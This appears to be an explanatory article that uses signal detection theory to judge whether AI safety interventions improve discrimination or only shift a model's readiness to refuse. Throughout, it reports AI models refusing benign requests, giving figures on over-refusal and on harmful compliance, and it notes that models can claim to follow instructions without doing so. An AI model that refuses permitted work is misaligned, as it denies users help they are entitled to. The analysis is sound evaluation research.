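# Illusory control in AI alignment interventions and how to detect it

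## Settings, trade-offs and what counts as control

Illusory control over an AI model is the mistaken belief that an intervention has made the model safer, when it has only exchanged one kind of error for another or affected something other than its stated target. The problem arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because developers judge most interventions by whether a measured rate goes up or down. Some measurement nearly always changes when they rewrite the instructions that precede a conversation, reweight training goals or alter the model's internal activity.

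In 2023, Mistral AI released a small chat model that answered many dangerous questions. It then offered a "guardrail" system prompt, a standing text that goes before the user's message and stresses safety. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested the model with and without this prompt on 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process. With the guardrail, full refusals of unsafe questions rose from 23.5% to 87.5%, but full refusals of safe questions also rose, from 0.8% to 9.6%. For instance, the model now declined to advise a film director on blowing up a fake hospital.

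The model gives out far less dangerous material, which is enough to call it safer for some uses. But a model that refused everything would also refuse every unsafe question, so a higher refusal rate alone cannot show that the model has become better at recognising danger. The trade-off was much worse with Llama 2's own safety prompt, which Meta later dropped. The prompt raised full refusals of unsafe questions from 97.5% to 99.5% (four more questions out of 200) and full refusals of safe questions from 14% to 38% (60 more out of 250). Even without the prompt, Llama 2 had not fully complied with any of the unsafe questions.

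### Refusal, reward and settings

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one. Together, these probabilities determine the model's output distribution, which is how likely each possible reply is, given the request. For a borderline question, the model may have a 30% chance of refusing and a 70% chance of answering. Training and prompting change behaviour by shifting these probabilities.

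Developers do much of this shifting through fine-tuning, which is further training after the model has learned from a large body of text. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) divides into three stages. First, developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations by people. Next, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model gives each reply a score *R* and predicts that people will prefer reply *a* to reply *b* with probability σ(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher.

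The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the reward model an "optimization target". Training therefore increases a learned score that is only a proxy for what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the language model may exploit errors in that score, so the last stage of training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, as measured by KL divergence.

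A refusal is a reply that declines the request. Over-refusal is refusing a benign request, and the opposite error, harmful compliance, is giving unsafe help. A setting, often called a "knob" in the literature, is any quantity or text that a developer can vary to change the model's behaviour, either in training or at inference (when the finished model is in use). Examples are the system prompt, the weight of safety against helpfulness in the reward, the strength of the KL penalty, the size of a steering vector (a direction added to the model's internal activations) and the temperature, which governs how random the sampling is. Developers can learn a setting's actual effect only by measuring it, because its name describes the effect its designer hoped for.

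### Operating points and the achievable frontier

Each value of a setting produces a pair or list of measured outcomes, called an operating point. For example, the Mistral model refuses 0.8% of safe questions and 23.5% of unsafe ones without its guardrail, and 9.6% and 87.5% with it. Sweeping a setting through many values produces a traced curve of operating points. The achievable frontier, or Pareto front, is the set of outcomes where no available method can improve one objective without worsening another. A traced curve may lie on that frontier or well below it.

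*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in 21 models with downloadable weights. The table below gives the rates for five of them on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around requests near the border of what is safe. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | On the frontier of these five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | Yes |
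| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | No |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | No |

Qwen-2.5-7B has lower rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance than Llama-3-8B, so a developer who cares only about these two errors has no reason to pick Llama. Airavata refuses four benign requests in ten and still gives unsafe help on more than one harmful request in nine. Even a model on the frontier can be a poor choice. Moving from Qwen to DeepSeek lowers over-refusal by about half a percentage point but raises harmful compliance by almost thirty points. Across all 21 models, the two error rates had practically no correlation (−0.03), which means that many models refuse benign requests without being any safer on harmful ones.

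A developer's change can move a model along the frontier of achievable trade-offs or move the frontier itself. Suppose a model refuses 5% of benign requests and complies with 10% of harmful ones, and the best available methods could also reach 12% over-refusal and 5% harmful compliance. A stricter prompt that takes the model to 12% and 5% moves it along the frontier. A new training method that reaches 5% and 5%, which no earlier method could reach, moves the frontier.

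Now suppose that the stricter prompt takes the model to 12% and 8%. Harmful compliance has fallen and over-refusal has risen, as in an ordinary trade-off, but the model has dropped below the frontier, because 5% was achievable instead of 8% at the same 12%. This can't be detected from before-and-after figures alone. The developer has to search over other methods to learn what else was achievable. A model that starts below the frontier can also improve without the frontier moving. Llama 2 without its prompt is arguably such a case, if full compliance is the harm that counts.

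OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that the trade-off frontier moved. The paper addresses a weakness of training a model either to comply or to refuse. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technically worded question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The new training scores each reply for helpfulness *h* and safety *s*, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product *h* · *s*. An unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little. The training therefore encourages a third option, such as giving general information without the dangerous detail.

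The team trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training, and asked human reviewers to compare them on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. However, OpenAI's automatic grader scored the new model slightly less safe on openly malicious requests in this category. The experiment compared only one setting of each method, so it doesn't show how close refusal training could have come at another setting.

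The same intervention can involve a trade-off in one model but not in another. *EmoRSS* (2026) presents a method for reducing the refusals that emotional wording provokes. The method reduced refusals of benign requests in both models for which the paper compares the effect on safety. Harmful compliance stayed the same in Llama-3.1-8B, so the method was a clear improvement there on the requests tested. In Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance rose from 0.52% to 2.08%, and the developer would have to decide whether fewer benign refusals are worth that increase.

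### Four forms of illusory control

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) proposes a sensible standard for judging whether an intervention on a model's internals gives real control, and the standard also applies in other contexts. It requires researchers to change the intervention's setting, check that the declared target moves reproducibly in the intended direction, and record how much benign behaviour moves with it. The resulting claim holds only for the model, intervention and measure tested. An apparent success can fall short of this standard in four ways.

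A setting may only move the model along a fixed trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, system prompts with different priorities. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The prompts had a much smaller effect on how well refusals separated harmful from benign requests, and the direction of that effect varied by model. The developer controls how often the model refuses, but claims illusory control if they report the resulting drop in harmful answers as better judgement.

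A setting may also change something other than what it is meant to control. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tests five prompting strategies meant to make models handle conflicts between retrieved documents more safely. All five made every model acknowledge the conflict more often, in 56% to 99% of cases. In Llama-3-8B, all five also made dangerous answers more frequent. The prompts changed what the model wrote about the evidence without improving how it used that evidence. One of them nearly halved dangerous answers in Qwen2.5-7B without increasing refusals, so the problem is the match between setting and model.

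Steering vectors can be mislabelled in a similar way. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) derived eleven directions from different kinds of non-compliance, including replies to incomplete questions and to questions that treat the model as a human being. Amplifying any of these directions increased refusals of harmful and benign requests together.

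In other cases, the intervention has no effect on its target, or one too small to distinguish from noise. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines guardrails that give an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) a forecast of its next action's consequences. On one benchmark, the rate of changed actions ranged from 88% to 95%, while the rate of safety improvement ranged from 0% to 20%, though the two rates have different denominators. Such frequent changes could make the guardrail seem effective. A stricter version, which let the forecast constrain the agent's choice, raised one model's safety score by 5.78 points but lowered its task completion by 4.66.

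Sampling noise is easy to underestimate. If a model complies with 10% of harmful requests of some type, a test on 200 of them drawn at random will usually give a figure between 6% and 14%, so a fall from 10% to 7% between two such tests is weak evidence of a real change. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

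Finally, a setting can change the measurement without changing the behaviour. Röttger and colleagues labelled replies by hand, and also tried an automatic count that treated any reply opening with phrases like "I'm sorry" as a refusal. GPT-4's answer to a question about disposing of a dead hamster began by expressing sympathy, so the program counted it as a refusal. On the safe questions, the program counted 13.2% of GPT-4's replies as refusals, while human readers counted 8.4%, including partial refusals. A prompt that made the model less apologetic would lower the automatic count even if the model answered no more questions than before.

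The opposite error also occurs. *EmoRSS* describes replies that acknowledge the user's feelings but never answer the question, and a refusal rate does not count these. Llama-3.1-8B gave a substantive answer to 98 of 128 benign emotional requests before the intervention and to 112 after it.

### When sliding along the frontier is the right choice

None of this makes a trade-off worthless. A developer who knows what the two errors cost should pick a point on the frontier deliberately, and a setting that does nothing except move the model along it is the right tool for the job. If harmful requests make up a share *p* of traffic, the expected cost per request is

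*p* × (harmful compliance rate) × (cost of a harmful answer) + (1 − *p*) × (over-refusal rate) × (cost of a needless refusal).

The invented model can be set to 5% over-refusal and 10% harmful compliance, or to 12% over-refusal and 5% harmful compliance. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the stricter setting is better when a harmful answer is more than about 139 times as bad as a needless refusal. That is surely true of help with a weapon, but probably not of a rude joke.

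Röttger and colleagues themselves consider some needless refusal tolerable if it makes a model significantly safer. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest writing system prompts so that a model's readiness to refuse reflects the relative seriousness of the two errors, refusing a safe request and complying with a harmful one. Doing this requires an estimate of how common harmful requests are, and developers often have only a rough one.

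It is unclear how far developers have to accept such trade-offs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, described safety-performance trade-offs as "poorly understood" and asked whether there are useful settings for adjusting them. It found mixed evidence. Constitutional AI, a training method based on written principles, had improved both safety and performance, while other work argued that safety may require significant sacrifices. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reported that newer methods had reduced the "safety tax", the general ability a model loses through safety training, but that a slight loss remained.

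## Telling greater willingness to refuse from better discrimination

An increase in refusals of harmful requests can reflect better discrimination between harmful and benign requests, or only a greater willingness to refuse. Signal detection theory uses the refusal rates for harmful and benign requests to calculate one measure of discrimination and another of willingness to refuse. Psychologists can use it wherever people have to tell two types of stimuli apart, as Stanislaw and Todorov wrote in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), and researchers now apply it to language models.

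### Sensitivity and criterion

In this use of the theory, a harmful request is a signal. The hit rate *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of benign requests that it refuses (its over-refusal rate).

The theory assumes that each request gives rise to some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when this amount exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from request to request. It forms one bell curve for benign requests and another, higher up the scale, for harmful ones. Two formulas follow:

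*d'* = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*FA*)]

The function z(*p*) gives the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) below which a share *p* of the curve lies, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity, *d'*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When *d'* is 0, the model refuses harmful and benign requests equally often. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a lower *c* means more refusals of both harmful and benign requests. Psychologists call a low criterion "liberal", though most people would call a model that refuses a lot cautious.

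Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones. Its *d'* is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and its *c* is +0.22. With a new system prompt, it refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of benign ones. Its *d'* is still 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, but its *c* has fallen to −0.22. Only the model's willingness to refuse has changed. If the new prompt had raised refusals of harmful requests to 90% and left refusals of benign ones at 10%, *d'* would have risen to 2.56.

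In the XSTest study, counting only full refusals, Mistral's guardrail prompt lowered *c* from 1.57 to 0.08 and raised *d'* from 1.69 to 2.46. The prompt mostly made the model more willing to refuse, but it seems to have improved discrimination too, although the starting *d'* is based on only two refusals among 250 safe questions. Llama 2's safety prompt lowered *c* from −0.44 to −1.14, and *d'* fell from 3.04 to 2.88.

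Better discrimination is worth more than a well-placed threshold when harmful answers are very costly. If the theory holds, the expected cost is lowest where *d'* · *c* equals the natural logarithm of

[(1 − *p*) × (cost of a needless refusal)] ÷ [*p* × (cost of a harmful answer)],

where *p* is again the harmful share of traffic. Say that one request in a hundred is harmful and that a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. With a *d'* of 2.12, the best threshold makes the model refuse 98% of harmful requests and 51% of benign ones. With a *d'* of 3.5, the best threshold gives 99% and 14%. No choice of threshold could bring the first model near that result.

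### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots *H* against *FA* for every possible threshold. Under the theory, its equation is z(*H*) = z(*FA*) + *d'*. The point with *H* = 80% and *FA* = 10% lies on the same curve as the point with *H* = 90% and *FA* = 20%. The point with *H* = 90% and *FA* = 10% lies on a higher curve.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request produces more evidence of harm than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. A *d'* of 2.12 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93, and a *d'* of 2.56 to about 0.97. Researchers can measure the AUC directly, without assuming bell curves, if they have a graded score for each request, but a refusal test usually yields only one operating point per setting. Gupta and Tanwisuth, for example, drew the ROC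 curves for their 13 models from estimates of *d'*, so the shape of those curves is an assumption.

The formulas also fail if a model refuses every harmful request or none of the benign ones, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual remedy, which Gupta and Tanwisuth use, is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before computing each rate. A model with no false alarms in 250 benign requests then has an *FA* of 0.5/251, or 0.2%.

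This correction limits *d'* to a maximum that depends on the size of the test. A single run with no mistakes gives a *d'* of about 3.6 on 8 harmful and 20 benign requests, the smallest set that Gupta and Tanwisuth analysed. On their full set of 600 harmful and 250 benign requests, it gives about 6.0. Developers therefore shouldn't compare the *d'* of near-perfect models across tests of different sizes.

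### Why accuracy can rise without better discrimination

Accuracy, the share of requests that a model handles correctly, depends on the model's sensitivity, its criterion and the mix of requests in the benchmark. The table applies the three operating points from the worked example to two benchmarks, one with 600 harmful and 250 benign requests and the other with 250 harmful and 600 benign.

| Harmful / benign requests refused | *d'* | *c* | Accuracy, mostly harmful benchmark | Accuracy, mostly benign benchmark |
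|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 | 82.9% | 87.1% |
| 90% / 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 87.1% | 82.9% |
| 90% / 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Moving from the first row to the second raises accuracy by four points on the mostly harmful benchmark, because the extra hits outnumber the extra false alarms. On the other benchmark, it lowers accuracy by the same amount. Real traffic usually has a much smaller share of harmful requests than either benchmark. If one request in a hundred were harmful, accuracy would fall from 89.9% to 80.1%.

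Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, found this effect in a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Here an unsafe building is the signal, and a warning corresponds to a refusal. Of the 65 buildings in the test, 37 were unsafe, and the model flagged only 10 of them. Zhou then lowered the probability threshold for a warning without changing the model. This could raise the share of unsafe buildings flagged from 27% to 100%, and it raised a standard score that balances missed cases against false alarms from 0.38 to 0.45.

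Accuracy can also be low when discrimination is good. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. The signal here is the model's own later refusal, not harm. Llama 3.1 405B discriminated better than GPT-5.2 (*d'* of 3.29 against 2.40), but only 80.0% of its predictions were right, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5.2. Llama predicted refusal far too readily (*c* = −0.86), while GPT-5.2's criterion was close to neutral, so correcting Llama's threshold would matter more than improving its discrimination.

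### Where the assumptions fail

A model's sensitivity depends on the prompts used to measure it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of *XSTest*'s safe questions. The same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of benign prompts that are harder to recognise as benign. Replacing *XSTest*'s safe questions with FalseReject would therefore lower every model's *d'* by at least 0.88, even if neither the model nor the harmful prompts changed. Gondil saw a similar drop near the boundary of what models will answer. GPT-5.2's *d'* for predicting its own refusals was 1.78 on requests it almost always answered and 0.51 on those it refused 20% to 40% of the time. Comparisons between settings are fair only on identical prompts, and the results may not hold for harder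 ones.

The theory also assumes one scale of evidence with one threshold, whereas a deployed system may have several. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that, on a hard set of benign prompts, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused nearly three-quarters of the over-refusals. If a developer loosened the system prompt but left the classifier unchanged, over-refusal on these prompts could not fall below 17.4%. Refusals of harmful requests could still fall, and *d'* would then drop even though the model and the classifier each discriminated as well as before.

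Sorting replies into refusals and everything else causes a related problem. Gupta and Tanwisuth count only plain refusals as hits. They group replies that decline a dangerous request but offer a safe alternative with clarifying questions and full answers. A prompt that encouraged such alternatives would therefore lower both the hit rate and *d'*, even if the model revealed no more harmful information. Partly for this reason, they caution that their *d'* describes refusal behaviour and does not directly measure whether a model recognises harm.

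A model may hold information that its behaviour doesn't reflect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, with a median *d'* between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the texts. The models' own answers were often close to chance and sometimes below it. Similarly, a model's refusals may have a low *d'* even if its internal activity clearly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

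### Unequal variances

The formulas for *d'* and *c* assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. That need not be so, because harmful requests could range from blatant to subtle while ordinary benign requests resemble one another more closely. Researchers can check by plotting z(*H*) against z(*FA*) for several thresholds. If the theory's bell curves are right, the points form a straight line. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains that the slope *s* of this line is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here that of the benign curve divided by that of the harmful one. A slope of 1 means equal widths, and a slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more for harmful requests. The appropriate measure of sensitivity is then

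*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(*H*) − *s* · z(*FA*)],

which equals *d'* when *s* is 1.

The difference is large enough to change the conclusion of the worked example. Suppose the slope is 0.6. Shifting only the threshold from the first operating point (80% and 10%) would then give 87% and 20%, not 90% and 20%. Under the ordinary formula, *d'* would fall from 2.12 to 1.95 even though discrimination had not changed. A model that did reach 90% and 20% would have improved, with *d*ₐ rising from 1.95 to 2.17, yet its *d'* would stay at 2.12. A single pair of refusal rates is not enough to determine which situation applies.

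Slopes this low do occur in language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gave factual questions to three small models and tested whether the probability they assigned to an answer separated correct answers from wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and sampling temperature. At the standard temperature it ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, compared with about 0.80 in studies of human memory. The two models with instruction training had lower slopes than the one without. These slopes describe confidence in facts and may not match those for refusals, but they make equal variances a poor default assumption. A developer can allow for this by computing *d*ₐ at several plausible slopes and checking whether the conclusion holds at each of them.

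### Testing whether the criterion moves alone

The theory's central claim is that influences on bias move the criterion without changing sensitivity. Laubrock tested this in November 2026 by having six open-weight base models, and versions of them with further training, tell human texts from AI texts. He told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. This information should make a model answer "AI" more or less readily, but it doesn't help the model tell the two kinds of text apart.

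Laubrock made 72 comparisons across models, kinds of text and orders of the answer options. The criterion moved in 48 of them, always towards "AI" when the stated share was higher. In the other 24 it could not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. Across all comparisons, *c* changed by 1.19 on average.

However, sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Reordering the answer options had a similar effect, changing *c* by 0.78 and *d'* by 0.16 on average. The results fit the theory better in the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough under both stated shares. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, and sensitivity in only three.

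The separation of willingness from discrimination was therefore approximate. It is good enough for interpreting a large shift in *c* with a small change in *d'*, but a change in *d'* of 0.1 or 0.2 is weak evidence that a setting has altered discrimination, even if the change is statistically reliable. Laubrock's task was not refusal, and the size of these side effects could differ for refusal. Some settings also inherently affect both quantities. Sampling temperature did so in Cacioli's experiment, partly because it changes which answer the model gives.

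### How small a change counts as none

To call a change a pure criterion shift, with no change in discrimination, researchers have to decide how much movement in *d'* to ignore. Zhou's explicit rule is that *d'* must move by no more than 0.10 and *c* by more than 0.10. If *d'* moves by more than 0.10, Zhou reports which of the two changed more.

The paper's main result fails the stricter condition. When Zhou added a direction associated with fear to the building inspector's internal activity, the share of unsafe buildings flagged rose from 27% to 76%. The criterion fell by 1.515, but *d'* fell too, by 0.493, so Zhou describes the effect as mostly a criterion shift, with no improvement in discrimination.

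A tolerance of 0.10 is hard to justify. At constant over-refusal, a gain of 0.10 in *d'* means four more refusals per hundred harmful requests for a model that refuses 50% of them, but only about half a refusal more per hundred for a model that refuses 97.5%. Using the same tolerance for *d'* and *c* also treats them unequally, since a change in only one of the two refusal rates always moves *d'* twice as far as *c*. The tolerance is also smaller than the average change that Laubrock found when he altered only the bias.

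Small samples make the rule even more fragile. Before steering, Zhou's model raised no false alarms on the 28 buildings that were not unsafe, and the correction for zero rates gave a *d'* of 1.52. One false alarm would have lowered *d'* to 1.03, almost exactly the value after steering, and the main result would then have counted as a pure criterion shift.

In Zhou's threshold experiment, the lower threshold produced 38 warnings, as many as the fear direction did, but *d'* fell from 1.52 to 0.53. A new cut-off on the same scores cannot change how well those scores separate the buildings, so the drop must come from the small sample, unequal variances or both. Zhou instead interprets it as a real loss of discrimination. The steered model's *d'* was 1.03 at a nearly identical criterion. Steering looks slightly better than moving the threshold, since it flagged 28 unsafe buildings instead of 25,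 but three buildings are too few to establish an improvement.

Comparing two settings at a similar criterion avoids much of this trouble because the result then depends less on the assumed shape of the curves. A tolerance can also come from data. Before collecting any results, Cacioli ran 10,000 rounds of simulation to derive a bound of 0.016 for changes in the area under the ROC curve. The observed changes were between 0.071 and 0.146, so a slightly different bound would have led to the same conclusion. For refusals, a developer could measure how much *d'* moves under changes that should affect only willingness to refuse, such as a different stated share of harmful requests. Smaller movements would then not count as evidence of better discrimination.

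## System prompts

The model receives the system prompt and the conversation as one sequence of tokens, with special markers separating the developer's text from the user's. The system prompt does not change the model's weights, but at each layer the model mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the developer's text affects how the model processes the request and how likely it is to refuse.

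*The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) defines this influence as *A*₁ − *A*₀, where *A*₀ is the model's activations (the numbers that make up its internal state) at the last token of a request without a safety instruction, and *A*₁ is the activations at the same token with one. If the instruction pushes every request equally far towards refusal, harmful and benign requests stay as far apart as before, so *c* falls and *d'* does not change. Discrimination improves only if the instruction pushes harmful requests further than benign ones. The paper describes earlier work which found that human-written safety prompts push both kinds of request towards refusal.

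A system prompt can improve discrimination by supplying facts the model lacks, for instance that the users are hospital pharmacists, but a general appeal to safety contains no such facts.

### The 13-model study

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts to find out which of the two quantities prompts change. The prompts fall into eight families, each with its own priority:

- answering directly
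- refusing unsafe requests
- clarifying ambiguous ones
- relying on evidence
- following higher-ranking instructions over lower-ranking ones
- treating quoted or retrieved text as data ("source isolation")
- offering safe help
- classifying or transforming harmful text without acting on it

Each family of prompts has three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. One vague refusal prompt is "Be safety-first when responding." Explicit prompts describe which requests to refuse, and third-level prompts add a fallback for uncertain cases.

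The requests stayed the same across system prompts. Ten open-weight models each received 600 harmful requests, 400 from HarmBench and 200 from XSTest, and XSTest's 250 safe questions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost.

The study reports effects as partial η², which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the statistical model doesn't explain. It ranges from 0 to 1.

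| Data | Prompt family: effect on *c* | Prompt family: effect on *d'* | Clarity: effect on *c* | Clarity: effect on *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | 0.286 | 0.080 | 0.188 | 0.014 |
| Ten open-weight models, 850 requests | 0.360 | 0.063 | 0.260 | 0.002 |
| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | 0.215 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.013 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt, with a partial η² of 0.914 for *d'* and 0.942 for *c*. On the same 850 requests, Gemma-4-31B had an average *d'* of 3.02, compared with 0.98 for a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama-70B. A developer who needs better discrimination should therefore try other models before rewriting the prompt.

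Clearer wording lowered the average criterion from 0.506 to 0.435 and then, with a fallback, to 0.363. Average *d'* was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, respectively. A model with exactly these averages would refuse 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of benign ones under vague prompts, and 80% and 5.8% under the clearest prompts.

The extra refusals may come from an added instruction, though, rather than from greater clarity. The vague prompts in most families don't mention refusing, but many of the fallback versions, even those for direct answering, include an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests.

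The small effect on *d'* may obscure differences between models, because the statistical analysis assumes that a prompt family shifts every model by the same amount and treats any departure from this as noise. A prompt that improved one model's discrimination and worsened another's would barely register. The published statistics imply that combinations of model and prompt typically departed from the uniform pattern by about 0.2 in *d'*, though some of that is sampling error. The study therefore shows that no prompt family reliably improves discrimination across models, but a particular prompt may still help a particular model.

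The measurements have weaknesses too. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, labelled every reply without seeing the request or the system prompt. Its labels stayed fairly consistent when the researchers reworded the judging instructions, but consistent labels can still be wrong. One human rater checked 105 replies from the three frontier models and agreed with the final labels on 68.6%. Agreement was better on refusals, which matter most for *d'* and *c*, at 18 of the 21 the rater identified.

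Prompts that encouraged clarification had a lower *d'* than prompts that encouraged direct answers (2.28 versus 2.46). This difference may only mean that models responded to some harmful requests with a question, since clarifying questions and safe help count as non-refusals.

The results for frontier models are the least certain because they come from few requests at low reasoning effort. The main finding doesn't depend on them, since the contrast between *c* and *d'* is larger without those three models.

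### Control over other behaviours

The same study contains evidence that prompts do more than move a refusal threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted 2.4 million replies into six behaviours, and each behaviour became more common under the prompts written to encourage it.

| Behaviour | Share under other prompts | Share under prompts encouraging it | Human labels that the judge matched |
|---|---|---|---|
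| Answering | 43.0% | 49.0% | 35 of 38 |
| Clarifying | 32.3% | 47.4% | 14 of 15 |
| Refusing | 15.5% | 20.8% | 18 of 21 |
| Safe help | 2.8% | 6.8% | 5 of 27 |
| Following higher-ranking instructions | 1.3% | 9.1% | No cases |
| Source isolation | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0 of 4 |

The rise in clarification is the best-supported of these changes, because it is large and the judge recognised clarifying questions well. Clarification doesn't fit on a single scale from answering to refusing, so an analysis of *d'* and *c* alone would miss real control over the model's behaviour. The bottom three rows are much weaker evidence. The judge also counted a reply as following higher-ranking instructions only if the model said in the reply that it was doing so, and a model can say it is obeying the system prompt without obeying it.

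About three-quarters of the items for the ten open-weight models came from IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions, so the percentages mostly don't describe responses to dangerous requests. Because the judge never saw the requests, the percentages also can't show whether the rise came from models asking for clarification when a request was ambiguous or from models questioning every user more often.

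Safe help could move the frontier itself. Suppose a model can't tell whether a question about toxic fumes comes from a worried parent or a poisoner. A refusal deprives the parent of an answer's whole value, while a full answer gives the poisoner all the dangerous help. With a partial reply, the parent loses a share *l* of the value and the poisoner gets a share *m* of the dangerous help.

A model that refused such questions with probability *r* and otherwise answered in full would cost the parent *r* on average and give the poisoner 1 − *r*. These two shares always add up to 1. A partial reply therefore beats every mixture of refusing and answering when

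*l* + *m* < 1.

A reply that lists which products not to mix but gives no quantities or methods might have *l* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.1, a clear improvement. A vague warning that still hints at the method might have *l* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.3, and the developer would do better to refuse some requests and answer others. On plainly benign requests, safe help is a milder form of over-refusal.

OpenAI's safe-completion training aims for replies with low values of both. It is unclear whether a system prompt can do the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not measure how useful or dangerous the safe-help replies were, and their judge missed most of those the human rater found.

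### Optimising the instruction

Dherin and colleagues report that optimising a safety instruction can reduce attack success (their term for harmful compliance) and over-refusal at the same time. This seems to conflict with the 13-model study.

The baseline was a one-sentence instruction to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse dangerous requests. In the main version of the method, an optimiser adjusted the sentence's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. The result no longer corresponds to any text, so a developer can use it only with direct access to the model. Other versions kept the sentence and optimised a short suffix.

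The optimiser worked on a quantity that the paper treats as the strength of the instruction:

λ = (*A*₁ · *A*₀) / (*A*₀ · *A*₀)

It minimised the average of −λ² over harmful requests plus ρ times the average of (1 − λ²)² over benign ones. This makes λ large on harmful requests and keeps it near 1 on benign ones, where 1 is the value without any instruction. A higher ρ puts more weight on keeping λ near 1 for benign requests.

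The name "strength" is only roughly accurate, because λ does not measure changes at right angles to *A*₀. The paper relies on the two activations staying closely aligned, with a cosine above 0.9. But at a cosine of 0.9, λ can equal 1 while the instruction changes the activations by almost half their original length. The behavioural results therefore matter more than the theory.

The team used 300 pairs of similar harmful and benign requests, split equally between optimising, choosing candidates and the final test. The table gives the test results, with *d'* and *c* calculated from the two error rates.

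| Instruction | Attack success | Over-refusal | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 11.6% | 1.82 | +0.28 |
| One sentence (baseline) | 13.8% | 19.6% | 1.95 | −0.12 |
| 275 words | 4.6% | 44.6% | 1.82 | −0.77 |
| Embeddings optimised through λ | 10.0% | 15.6% | 2.30 | −0.14 |
| Embeddings optimised with an older method | 8.9% | 10.7% | 2.59 | −0.05 |

The first three rows agree with the 13-model study. The 275-word instruction cut attack success by more than four-fifths but left *d'* the same as with no instruction. Adding a human-written suffix to the baseline sentence had a similar effect before any optimisation, with *d'* at 1.94 and *c* at −0.31.

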